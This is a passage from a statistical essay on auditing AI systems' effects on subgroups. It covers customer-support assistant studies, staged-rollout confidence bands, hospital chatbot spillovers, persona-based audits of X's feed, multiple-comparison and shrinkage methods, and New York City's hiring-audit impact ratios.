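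Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by plotting the output of the top, middle and bottom thirds over time. They argue that it would make the top third's output fall after adoption, and output rose in all three groups. But the top third's output would also rise if regression to the mean lowered it by 0.1 and the assistant raised it by 0.3.

The decline in quality among the best agents is even harder to interpret. The index selects agents partly for high satisfaction scores, which come from surveys of a random sample of customers. Some of those scores are high by chance, so some decline is to be expected. But agents with over a year of tenure also showed small declines in quality, and tenure does not depend on chance survey results.

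For the same reason, the results by tenure usefully support the skill pattern, but they have their own weakness. New agents improve quickly without any assistant, from about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months. The formula and results table for the tenure groups omit the control for this improvement. They list the agent's skill group instead, which never changes and so adds nothing to α_i. However, a figure caption does list months of tenure among the controls. If the regression did omit the control, some of the 0.71 for the newest agents is ordinary learning.

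In a simpler comparison, agents who had the assistant from their first month were resolving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, far sooner than agents who never had it. Neither bad luck nor ordinary learning explains the gap, but the two groups are different people, and managers chose who got the assistant.

### A band for staged rollouts

The band that Imai and colleagues developed for staged rollouts compares agents with the same prior skill. It starts from a separate effect for each adoption group and each period. Let A be the month in which an agent first gets the assistant. Write Y_t(a) for the agent's outcome in month t after adoption in month a, and Y_t(0) for the outcome without the assistant. The effect in month t on agents who adopted in month a and have prior skill x is

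θ_a,t(x) = E[ Y_t(a) − Y_t(0) | A = a, X = x ]

This is an average over adopters only, whereas g(x) also includes people who never use the system.

The method replaces unconfoundedness with parallel trends. Among agents with the same Z, those who adopted in month a would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, on average, as those who were still waiting:

E[ Y_t(0) − Y_t−1(0) | Z, A = a ] = E[ Y_t(0) − Y_t−1(0) | Z, still waiting ]

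Parallel trends is an assumption about changes in output rather than levels, so it can hold when unconfoundedness, which concerns levels, fails. Suppose managers pick ambitious agents, who always resolve 0.3 more problems an hour than others with the same Z. Unconfoundedness then fails, and comparing levels overstates the effect by 0.3 problems an hour. Parallel trends still holds because the advantage is constant, so subtracting each agent's earlier output removes it.

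Conversely, unconfoundedness can hold when parallel trends fails. Suppose managers send agents for training after one unlucky month, and the bad luck doesn't last. Without the assistant, those agents would later do as well as similar colleagues, so unconfoundedness holds. But their output would rise from an unusually low starting point, so parallel trends fails. An auditor therefore needs to know how managers chose agents before deciding which assumption is more believable. The method also assumes that agents don't change their behaviour in anticipation of the assistant, and that they keep the assistant once they have it.

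For one adoption month a and one later month t, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Take the agents who adopted in month a and those still waiting in month t. Calculate each agent's change since the month before adoption, Y_t − Y_a−1.
2. Fit a model m(Z) that predicts this change among waiting agents, and a model p(Z) of the probability that an agent is an adopter rather than still waiting.
3. Subtract the predicted change from the actual one. Give each waiting agent a weight of p(Z)/(1 − p(Z)), so that the waiting agents as a group resemble the adopters.
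4. Compare the weighted averages for adopters and waiting agents near each value of x, using local regression.
5. Calculate the standard error at each x and a critical value for the whole range, from the formula for the original band or by a bootstrap.

With G equal to 1 for adopters and 0 for others, and W equal to the weight for waiting agents and 0 for others, steps 3 and 4 estimate

θ_a,t(x) = E[ ( G / E[G | X = x] − W / E[W | X = x] ) · ( Y_t − Y_a−1 − m(Z) ) | X = x ]

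Like the original score, this one is doubly robust, with m and p as the two models. Imai and colleagues fit local parabolas with a bandwidth chosen for straight lines, which is equivalent to estimating the smoothing bias and subtracting it. They tried the method on minimum-wage increases in 2,284 American counties. In the year of an increase, the effect on teenage employment was close to zero whatever the county's poverty rate. Estimates for later years were slightly negative, with wider bands.

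In customer support, the benefit would come from comparing agents within each level of prior skill. The figures in this table are invented.

| Change in problems resolved per hour | Low prior skill | High prior skill |
|---|---|---|
| Agents who got the assistant | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Waiting agents with the same prior skill | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Effect, compared with the average waiting agent (no change) | 0.6 | 0.0 |
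| Effect, compared with waiting agents of the same skill | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Comparing adopters with the average waiting agent suggests that only less skilled agents benefit. Comparing them with waiting agents of the same skill level removes the rebound, and both less and more skilled agents gain. This works only if the auditor measures skill over the same months for adopters and waiting agents, and if managers did not use recent luck to choose among agents with the same score.

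A band would also show where along the skill range the gain disappears, which five averages can't. It might reveal losses among the very best agents that the average for the top fifth hides. But each combination of adoption month and later month has its own curve, based on perhaps a few hundred adopters, so the bands would be wide. To narrow them, the auditor can average the curves, for instance over all agents in their third month with the assistant.

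An auditor who reports the curves separately needs a larger critical value. Imai and colleagues seem too optimistic when they say that the formula's critical value covers all the curves together if the curves share a bandwidth. Their bootstrap version, which records the largest error across all the curves, is safer.

The method also needs complete records for every agent over the whole period, but industry estimates suggest that contact centres lose about 60% of their agents each year. The assistant seems to have made newer agents less likely to leave. If an auditor kept only agents with complete records, the assistant would therefore have affected who was in the groups being compared.

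### Where the more skilled gain more

A randomised trial in Kenya found the opposite skill pattern. Alex Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* describes how Otis and colleagues randomised access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp among 640 small-business owners. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), the adviser raised the stronger owners' revenue by 15%, while the weaker owners did worse with it than without it.

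Regression to the mean can't explain this result, because weak owners would rebound equally with or without the adviser. On this point the Kenyan trial, though much smaller, is better evidence than the customer-support study.

The two findings can both be true. Imas argues that less experienced workers gain more when they have a well-defined task within the AI's competence and use the tool. A support agent gets a suggested reply to a specific question, while a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, reports that stronger entrepreneurs were more likely to act on advice specific to their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* suggests instead that weaker owners had trouble spotting bad advice. Either explanation implies that skill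 at the task and skill at judging advice are different subgroup variables, and an audit may need both.

The evidence on entrepreneurs is mixed, however. The review also cites a 2025 study by Cao and Bhatia, in which AI's effect in encouraging people to start a business was largest among those without management experience or advanced business education.

Most of the newer evidence still shows larger gains for less skilled people. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites a 2025 study by Schwarcz and colleagues in which o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, helped law students with lower grades more, without making the best students' work worse. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, less educated participants also gained more. Lobentanzer adds METR's trial of 16 experienced software developers, who took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools. That fits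 the pattern, but the trial included no novices for comparison.

None of these studies gave the same workers both an older and a newer model, so they can't show whether the pattern is changing. The lack of any gain for the most skilled workers may be the part least likely to last. The customer-support assistant had learned largely from the best agents, so they had little to learn from it. A model that outperforms the best agents could help them too.

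### Effects on people who do not use the system

A staged comparison assumes that the assistant has no effect on agents still waiting for it. In a team where 70% of agents have it, the others might copy better replies from colleagues, or managers might raise everyone's targets. If the assistant helps its users resolve 0.4 more problems an hour and their waiting teammates 0.1 more, the comparison gives 0.3 and misses the benefit to the teammates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that agents work individually, which makes large spillovers less likely. In about 50 of the 133 teams, no agent had the assistant during the study, so an auditor could look for spillovers by comparing agents in those teams with waiting agents in the others. But those teams were not chosen at random, and they may differ in other ways.

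Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, designed an experiment to detect such spillovers at a public hospital in Sichuan, China. For a month in the summer of 2025, some patients who booked online received a link to a chatbot with which they could discuss their symptoms before the appointment. The researchers first chose 117 of the 179 physicians at random to see some patients with chatbot access, while the other 62 saw none. They then randomly offered the chatbot for half of the appointments with the 117. This design allows two comparisons:

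- Patients with and without the offer who see the same physicians differ only in the offer, which gives the direct effect.
- Patients without the offer who see the two kinds of physician differ only in whether their physician also sees chatbot users, which gives the spillover.

The chatbot usually attached warnings to any mention of medicines but recommended diagnostic tests freely. In line with this advice, offering the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and increased the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Chen and colleagues found no spillover. Patients without the chatbot got similar treatment from both kinds of physician, and the physicians' practice no longer differed once the experiment ended.

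This result applies to a setting with little chatbot use. When offered the chatbot for a visit, patients used it only 17% of the time, so the 117 physicians met a user in about 9% of online bookings. A third of all outpatients came without booking online, which lowers the share among all outpatients to about 6%. Physicians might well change their habits if half of their patients arrived with an AI's advice, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the exposure rate they studied.

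The spillover estimate is also less precise than the number of visits suggests, because it comes from comparing 117 physicians with 62. If differences between physicians account for 5% of the variation in whether a visit includes a test, the margin of error for the spillover would be about 3.2 points, larger than the direct effect. Adjusting for each physician's earlier practice could reduce this margin considerably.

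Effects can also carry over from one visit to the next. A patient might have the offer for one appointment and not for another, and patients who had once had it were still getting more tests months later. Outcomes at some visits without the offer may therefore reflect an earlier offer. The main results for prescriptions and tests held when Chen and colleagues used only each patient's first visit.

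The same experiment shows how randomisation protects a subgroup finding from regression to the mean. The chatbot reduced prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine mainly among physicians who had prescribed a lot of it in the five months before. Some of them had probably prescribed more than usual in those months, but any return to their usual rate affected their patients with and without the chatbot equally. The finding that effects were larger among physicians who welcome patients' own research is less secure, because the survey of this attitude took place after the experiment.

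A company could apply the same design to its writing assistant by giving no one access in some teams and a random half of the people access in the others. Adding teams in which nearly everyone has access would show whether spillovers grow as more people use the assistant.

### A system that changes during the study

The company behind the customer-support assistant updated it as often as once a month, so an agent's gain could grow because the assistant improved or because the agent learned to use it. Suppose agents who start in October gain 0.30 problems an hour in October and 0.36 in November, and those who start in November gain 0.34 in their first month. The difference of 0.04 between the two groups' first months estimates the effect of the update. The difference of 0.02 between the groups in November, when both use the same version, estimates the effect of practice. Both estimates require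 the October and November starters to be otherwise alike.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the first months of use among early, middle and late adopters and found similar effects, which suggests that the updates made little difference on average. They did not split this comparison by skill, so they could have missed an update that helped only the best agents. The timing of adoption can also create a false link between skill and benefit. If managers train the strongest agents first and the assistant then improves, weaker agents spend more of their time with the better version and seem to benefit more from AI in general.

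Replacing the whole model can change more than a monthly update does. Chen and colleagues sent their patients' first messages to six widely used models from several developers. All six recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 92% to 99% of the replies that mentioned them. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%, and it differed even between models from the same developer. A hospital that switched models might therefore see the same increase in testing but a different effect on prescriptions. An auditor should record which version each person used and when, and not assume that subgroup effects measured with one model hold for its replacement.

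## Audits that compare hundreds of groups

The customer-support study reported 50 subgroup estimates, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reported 252. The researchers tested whether the social network X, formerly Twitter, shows different posts to people who differ only in age, gender or location. Real people of different ages also behave differently online, so the researchers used AI agents whose behaviour they could hold fixed.

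### An audit with invented users

The team wrote 14 personas, each combining demographic details based on US census data with a political type defined by the Pew Research Center. A language model, GPT-4o, ran the accounts. Given the persona's description and a post, it chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

For each persona, the team planned 80 accounts and randomly assigned 20 to each of four conditions. In the baseline condition, the profile that the platform could see matched the persona. In each of the others, the team changed one visible signal, which was the location of the internet address, the birth date, or the gender suggested by the display name. The persona behind the account stayed the same, so the audit needed no adjustment covariates. Only 826 of the 1,120 planned accounts got through registration, which left about 15 for each persona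 and condition. (The abstract gives the planned number.)

The accounts browsed for up to 24 days from election day in November 2024, dividing their time between the platform's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The team measured six kinds of post: political, left-leaning, right-leaning, toxic, polarising, and posts by authors with many followers. The outcome for each kind was its share of the algorithmic feed minus its share of the chronological feed. Fourteen personas, three signals and six outcomes give 252 effects.

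The signals made little difference on average across the personas. Two of the 18 average effects were significant at the 5% level, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the 252 persona-level effects, 26 were significant, compared with about 12.6 expected by chance.

The 252 tests are not independent. Every left-leaning post is also a political post, and each persona's three signals share one baseline group, so an odd week in that group would shift three effects together. The number of tests that are significant by chance therefore varies more than it would if the tests were independent. With independent tests, 26 or more would be significant by chance in fewer than one audit in a thousand.

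The team's joint tests allow for some of this overlap. For each kind of post, the F statistic is roughly the average of the squares of the 42 effects, each measured in standard errors, so it should be near 1 if no signal has an effect. It ranged from 1.49 for polarising posts to 2.02 for left-leaning ones, and all six tests rejected the hypothesis that every effect was zero. The weaker results are less certain than their p-values indicate, because standard errors estimated from 15 accounts are noisy, which pushes the statistic up a little.

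A rejection means that at least one of the 42 effects is real, but it doesn't identify which. It also doesn't show that the effects differ, since a signal that changed every persona's feed equally would lead to a rejection. Morosini and colleagues infer that the effects differ because the averages are close to zero. That inference is reasonable, but the signs of the individual effects are poor evidence of a difference. The altered birth date made some personas look older and others younger, so one consistent response to age can produce opposite signs.

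### What it would take to believe one effect

If chance accounts for about 12.6 of the 26 significant effects, roughly half of them are false, and we cannot tell which ones from the count. Morosini and colleagues therefore call the persona-level analysis exploratory.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of error by the number of tests. For 252 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/252, or about 0.0002. An effect must then be 3.72 standard errors from zero, instead of the 1.96 required for a single test. With 15 accounts on each side of a comparison, a more exact calculation raises 3.72 to about 4.3.

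A bootstrap maximum, like the one used for the birth-weight bands, would allow for the overlap between the tests. The auditor would resample whole accounts, so that all six outcomes from one account stay together. This would probably lower the threshold only slightly. Even if the overlap made 252 tests equivalent to 100 independent ones, the threshold would fall only from 3.7 to about 3.5.

The audit was too small for such thresholds. For left-leaning posts, the average effects have standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points, which implies roughly 1.8 points for a single persona. An effect would then have to reach 6.7 points to pass the Bonferroni threshold, which is more than left-leaning posts' entire 6.5% share of the chronological feed. The team would have needed about 80 accounts per persona and condition, or about 4,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of confirming an effect of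 3.5 points. Repeating only the 26 significant comparisons with new accounts would take fewer resources, and the threshold would be 3.1 standard errors.

### Simultaneous bounds on gaps in performance

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed bounds for audits with very many groups, which may overlap. They measure gaps in how well a model performs:

ε(G) = E[ L | G ] − θ

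Here L is a measure of performance, such as 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, G is a group, such as women under 25, and θ is a target, such as the average for everyone.

The obvious approach is to bootstrap the largest estimation error over all groups and use it as everybody's margin. This fails because a group of three people can have an enormous error. The smallest groups then determine the margin for all the others, and the bootstrap can't estimate it reliably anyway. Cherian and Candès instead multiply each error by the square of the group's share of the data, P(G), before taking the maximum. If t is the value that this maximum stays below with 95% probability, the lower bound is

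ε̂(G) − t / P(G)²

The bootstrap now works, but the bounds for small groups are too wide to be useful. A group with 5% of the data has a margin 100 times as wide as that of a group with 50%, although its standard error is only about three times as large.

To fix this, they also divide each error by a scaling factor before taking the maximum:

s(G) = σ · max(P(G), p*)^(3/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of L and p* is a minimum share, such as 1%. The bound becomes ε̂(G) − t · s(G) / P(G)², with t recalculated. Above the minimum share, margins now grow with shrinking group size at the same rate as ordinary standard errors. Below it they still grow much faster, and a group with 0.25% of the data has a margin eight times as wide as that rate would give. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) also cautions that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups.

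The collection of groups can even be infinite, provided it has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of people that the groups can divide in every possible way. The collection of all age ranges qualifies, but the collection of all possible sets of people doesn't, because it always contains a "group" made up of exactly those people for whom the model failed. The guarantee holds for large samples. In one series of simulations, bounds meant to hold for all groups 90% of the time did so 81% of the time with 200 people and 88% with 1,600.

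Cherian and Candès applied their methods to COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among 2,525 defendants rated high-risk, they found with 90% confidence that African-Americans were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely than white defendants to reoffend within two years, so by this measure a high rating predicted reoffending at least as well for African-Americans. They then looked for groups that the software wrongly rated high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points above average. They grouped 6,781 defendants by every combination of race, sex and age, and flagged nearly every group under 25; among African-Americans, the problem was concentrated in the young.

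These results concern the accuracy of a score and don't show whether anyone received a harsher decision because a judge saw it. An auditor could probably bound effects the same way, with the doubly robust score as L, since its average within a group is the effect on that group. Cherian and Candès do not prove this, and the method would also require overlap, unconfoundedness and accurate models.

### Groups that an algorithm finds

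Morosini and colleagues fixed their personas and signals in advance. Their 252 tests still needed a correction for multiple comparisons, but the number to correct for was known. When an algorithm searches the data for the users who fare worst, an auditor often can't count the groups it might have found. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that ordinary intervals overstate the evidence when an auditor uses the same data to define a group and to test it.

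Sample splitting avoids this. The auditor finds groups in one half of the data and tests them in the other, correcting only for the number of groups tested. Cherian and Candès recommend sample splitting for flagging groups from an infinite collection, for example with a decision tree whose final branches become the groups.

Splitting the data leaves only half of it for each test, which makes standard errors 41% larger. If an auditor tests five candidates on the second half, the threshold is 2.58 of the larger standard errors, or 3.64 of the original ones. That is barely lower than the 3.72 for testing all 252 effects on the full data, and the auditor may have picked the wrong five from the first half. Splitting is more useful when the search covers thousands of possible groups, or when the auditor tests only one candidate. Bi and colleagues add that a rare group can be missing from one half.

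Li and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, replace the search through groups with a search along one ranking. (This is Kosuke Imai, not the Imai of the band for staged rollouts.) An algorithm gives everyone a score that predicts how much they will benefit from a treatment. The quantity of interest is the average effect among the top fraction p:

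Ψ(p) = E[ Y1 − Y0 | score in the top p ]

They construct a lower confidence limit for Ψ(p) that holds for every p at once. The auditor can then look at the whole curve, pick the fraction with the highest limit, and still trust that limit. To find the people harmed most, the auditor reverses the ranking and the sign of the effect.

The band is valid even if the algorithm is wrong, and a useless score produces a flat curve. The method does require that the treatment is randomly assigned, that people are randomly sampled, and that one person's treatment doesn't affect another person. The score must also have no ties, the effect must vary fairly smoothly with the score, and outcomes must not be too extreme. For the band to describe the fitted ranking, the algorithm must learn from separate data. In simulations, the 95% band contained the whole curve 96.8% to 98.1% of the time, compared with 86.6%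 to 94.8% for pointwise limits. The band was about 36% to 46% wider than those limits.

Li and Imai applied the method to an old trial of an oestrogen drug for advanced prostate cancer. Average survival was 0.3 months shorter with the drug than with a placebo. They trained four algorithms on 103 patients and evaluated the rankings on the other 149.

| Algorithm | Share selected | Estimated gain in months | 90% lower limit |
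|---|---|---|---|
| BART (a sum of many decision trees) | 24.8% | 29.5 | 1.58 |
| Causal tree | 17.4% | 43.4 | 0.62 |
| Causal forest | 27.5% | 22.0 | −4.02 |
| Lasso | 100% | −3.5 | −13.72 |

The gap between estimates and limits is a good reason to distrust the estimates. The causal tree's estimate of 43 months is based on about 26 patients, all younger than 71.5 and without a history of cardiovascular disease. The limits are also fragile. Each one allows a 10% risk of error for its own algorithm, so someone who tries all four and reports the best has up to a 40% risk of error. BART's limit would fall below zero if its margin were 6% wider, and any reasonable correction for trying four algorithms would widen it by more than that.

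### Controlling the share of false flags

Bonferroni and the simultaneous bounds limit the chance of even one false finding. An auditor with hundreds of groups may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false flags among all flags. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out for groups:

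1. Sort the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k · α/m, where α is the permitted rate, such as 10%.
3. Flag the k groups with the smallest p-values.

The threshold adapts to the amount of harm in the data. With 252 tests and α at 10%, the p-value cutoff in an audit with 26 flags would be 0.0103, or 2.57 standard errors, compared with 3.72 for Bonferroni. Cherian and Candès, who used this procedure for their COMPAS flags, argue that a false flag does less damage than a false certificate of fairness. I find this persuasive when a flag only starts an investigation. If nine flags in ten are right, investigators will rarely waste their time, and they will find many harmed groups that a stricter method would miss.

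The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, and a particular group on it may well be a false alarm. It also requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a certain way. Cherian and Candès prove that it holds in large samples for groups that don't overlap and for yes-or-no outcomes, and expect it to hold more widely.

If a minority is the only group harmed and no other p-value is small, k is 1 and the threshold is α/m, the same as Bonferroni's, so the procedure makes the harm no easier to detect. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that when no group is harmed, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging any group.

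### Pulling estimates towards the average

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the whole approach of widening intervals. They doubt that an effect in social science is ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false rejections than about getting the sign or the size of an effect wrong. They also object that corrections treat each group as if the others contained no information about it. A hierarchical model uses that information by assuming that the true effects come from a common distribution. In the simplest version,

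shrunk estimate = average + w · (estimate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. The model estimates τ from the data. Noisy estimates move a long way towards the average and precise ones hardly move. If the groups differ greatly, τ is large and nothing moves much.

Their best evidence is a simulation based on coaching for a school test in eight schools, with small true differences between them. Ordinary comparisons between pairs of schools were significant 7% of the time, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. Shrinkage can also detect more effects than a correction for multiple comparisons does. In a trial of services for premature babies, broken down by site and birth weight, four of eight Bonferroni intervals for one weight group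 included zero, while none of the model's intervals came close to zero.

Shrinkage can make intervals less reliable for a group that really is different. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials of a drug that works for most patients but has no effect in a group that makes up 30% of them. Ordinary 95% intervals for that group contained the true effect 95% of the time, but shrunk intervals did so only 73% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Shrinkage moved the group's estimates towards a benefit it did not have. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* (2024) had found coverage as low as 78%.

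Yet the shrunk estimates correctly ranked that group worst more often, in 63% to 67% of the trials compared with 51% for the ordinary estimates, because shrinkage moderated the estimates for small, noisy groups that would otherwise have come last by chance. An auditor could therefore use shrunk estimates to choose which groups to investigate and unshrunk ones to report the effects in those groups.

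In GALLIUM, a lymphoma trial, the drug reduced the rate of progression or death by 34% overall. Among low-risk patients, the ordinary estimate was a 17% increase, with an interval from a 37% decrease to a 119% increase. Wolbers and colleagues' shrinkage models instead estimated decreases of between 11% and 32%. These estimates may well be closer to the truth, since the group had only 40 events. But a reader who saw only the shrunk figure would not know that the group's own data suggested harm.

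The model also has to match the structure of the audit. Gelman and colleagues warn against treating 120 combinations of sex, race, treatment and outcome as interchangeable. The same warning applies to the 252 effects on X, because there is no reason to expect a birth date's effect on toxic posts to resemble a display name's effect on political posts. A suitable model would have separate terms for persona, signal and outcome.

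### Ten departments under each method

Suppose an audit of the writing assistant covers ten departments. The first five in the table have 400 employees each, and the other five have 100 each. Half of each department uses the assistant, and output has a standard deviation of four documents, so the standard errors are 0.4 for the larger departments and 0.8 for the smaller ones. The example is invented, so we know the true effects.

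| Department | True effect | Estimate | 95% interval, department alone | 95% intervals for all ten at once | Shrunk estimate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 to 2.1 | 0.2 to 2.4 | 1.1 (0.4 to 1.8) |
| Support | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.1 to 2.1 | 0.9 (0.2 to 1.6) |
| Engineering | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | −0.5 to 1.7 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.3) |
| Finance | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 | −0.7 to 1.5 | 0.4 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
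| Marketing | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.7 | −0.2 to 2.0 | 0.8 (0.1 to 1.5) |
| Design | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 to 3.7 | −0.1 to 4.3 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.2) |
| Training | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.3 to 1.9 | −1.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.5) |
| Procurement | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 to 2.5 | −1.3 to 3.1 | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) |
| Archives | 0.0 | −1.7 | −3.3 to −0.1 | −3.9 to 0.5 | −0.4 (−1.4 to 0.6) |
| Translation | −1.6 | −1.7 | −3.3 to −0.1 | −3.9 to 0.5 | −0.4 (−1.4 to 0.6) |

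(The simultaneous intervals use a critical value of 2.80. The shrinkage uses an average of 0.53 and a τ of 0.69, both estimated from the ten results and then treated as known.)

The unadjusted intervals show gains in four departments and harm in Archives and Translation. Only the Archives finding is false, so the unadjusted intervals do rather well here. They would do much worse in an audit where the assistant had no effect on anyone, because every finding would then be false.

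The simultaneous intervals avoid the false alarm about Archives, but they also miss the harm to the translators and all the gains except the one in Sales.

Shrinkage detects the same four gains as the unadjusted intervals and detects no harm. Its estimates are the most accurate overall, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.42 documents instead of 0.65. But for the translators, shrinkage raises the error from 0.1 to 1.2 documents, and the shrunk interval excludes the true effect. Their raw estimate happened to be unusually accurate, but shrinkage would understate the harm to them in most repetitions of the audit.

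The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, testing only for harm at a 10% false discovery rate, flags both Archives and Translation. Each has a one-sided p-value of 0.017, and the second-smallest p-value must be below 0.02. Without the bad luck that gave Archives its low p-value, Translation would have needed a p-value below 0.01, and the audit would have missed it.

Archives and Translation have identical estimates and standard errors, so none of these methods could tell them apart without more data. If the auditor followed up only these two departments, they would need about 240 employees' worth of new data to have an 80% chance of confirming the harm to the translators. A department of 100 could supply that only over several months.

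### Who has to prove what

Small groups lose precision mostly because of their size, not the correction for multiple comparisons. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups in a European example that combines a few characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and nationality. Going from 252 groups to 2,592 raises the Bonferroni threshold by only 15%, from 3.72 to 4.27 standard errors, but spreading the same people over ten times as many groups more than triples the standard errors.

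*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which the uncertainty about a group exceeds the disparity itself. It proposes a training method that corrects only statistically certified disparities. This keeps a model from fitting noise, but it leaves real disparities uncorrected in groups too small for certification.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that no group should face a lower standard of fairness than others. They criticise a rule that multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

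They also distinguish two burdens of proof. An optimist considers a model fair until the data show that it falls below a standard for some group, and a pessimist considers it unfair until the data show that it meets the standard for every group. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy. By their formulas, which ignore multiple testing, the optimist would accept a measured accuracy as low as about 59% in a group of 50 people, while the pessimist would require about 80%. In a group of 1,000, the two thresholds are about 68% and 72%.

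An auditor who reports harm only where the whole simultaneous interval is below zero presumes that a group is unharmed unless there is strong evidence otherwise, so a company benefits from collecting little data on its minorities. Under an equivalence test, like the one for the chatbot trial, small samples count against the company, which gives it a reason to collect more data. It can sample small groups more heavily without taking many places from the rest of the survey. A survey of 2,000 employees in proportion to headcount would include only 20 people from a group with 1% of the staff. Including 200 from that group, with the total still at 2,000, would cut the group's standard error by about two-thirds and reduce the number of other employees surveyed by less than a tenth.

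## What audit laws measure and what data they open

The law partly determines how many people an audit covers and what the auditor knows about them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires annual audits of automated hiring tools. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks they create and to share data with approved researchers. Neither law requires anyone to estimate a system's effect on the people it reaches.

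### New York City's impact ratio

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's Local Law 144, describes it as the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use a tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

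DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) covers only tools whose output is the sole criterion in a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that the law doesn't cover employers if human managers play the predominant role. State lawmakers have proposed bills to close this gap.

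For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. This can miss the gap that matters. Suppose that half of each of two equally large groups score above the median, but 15% of one group and 5% of the other are in the top tenth. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer who interviews only the top tenth will pick the first group three times as often.

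The impact ratio measures an outcome gap, so it can be low even when a tool helps a group. If the tool raises the group's selection rate from 10% to 20% and the leading group's rate with the tool is 25%, the group's chances have doubled but its impact ratio is only 0.80. The required data don't allow an estimate of the effect either. The auditor must normally use records from the tool's own use, which cover only applicants the tool assessed, so there is no overlap.

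The calculation also doesn't adjust for covariates. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ, allows an audit to combine several employers' records even if they hire for different kinds of job. Suppose a tool selects half of the applicants at one employer and a tenth at another, with equal rates for men and women at each. If 80% of the men apply to the first employer and 80% of the women to the second, the combined selection rates are 42% for men and 18% for women. The impact ratio for women is then 0.43, although it is 1 within each employer. Combining records could also hide a real gap.

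Other choices are up to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the audit may cover the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it, and these options could give quite different ratios.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that make such decisions, comes closer to measuring a causal effect. It compares decisions about invented people whose profiles differ only in the name, so any difference in the decisions comes from the name or from randomness in the agent's answers. The comparison gives useful evidence about how a tool decides, but it doesn't show how real applicants would have fared without the tool.

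### How much of the ratio is chance

Suppose the most selected group is also the largest, and the tool selects 25% of it. In a smaller group it selects 8 of 40 applicants, or 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.80. That is the usual threshold in a long-standing American rule of thumb, which treats anything lower as a sign of discrimination. (Local Law 144 itself has no threshold.)

The rate of 20% has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/40), or 6.3 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 32%. Dividing by 25% gives a ratio between about 0.3 and 1.3, even if the 25% is exact. The tool could be selecting this group at less than a third of the leading rate, or at a higher rate than the leading group. With the same two rates, the smaller group would need about 250 applicants before the interval excluded a ratio of 1, and about 540 if the intervals had to hold for 14 groups at once.

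DCWP's rule doesn't require any kind of interval. In one of its examples, a tool scores 168 candidates for "culture fit", and the audit divides them into 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity, two of which contain four people each. Asian women get an impact ratio of 0.33 because 25% of them (3 of 12) scored above the median, compared with 75% in the two groups with the highest rates, one of which has only four members.

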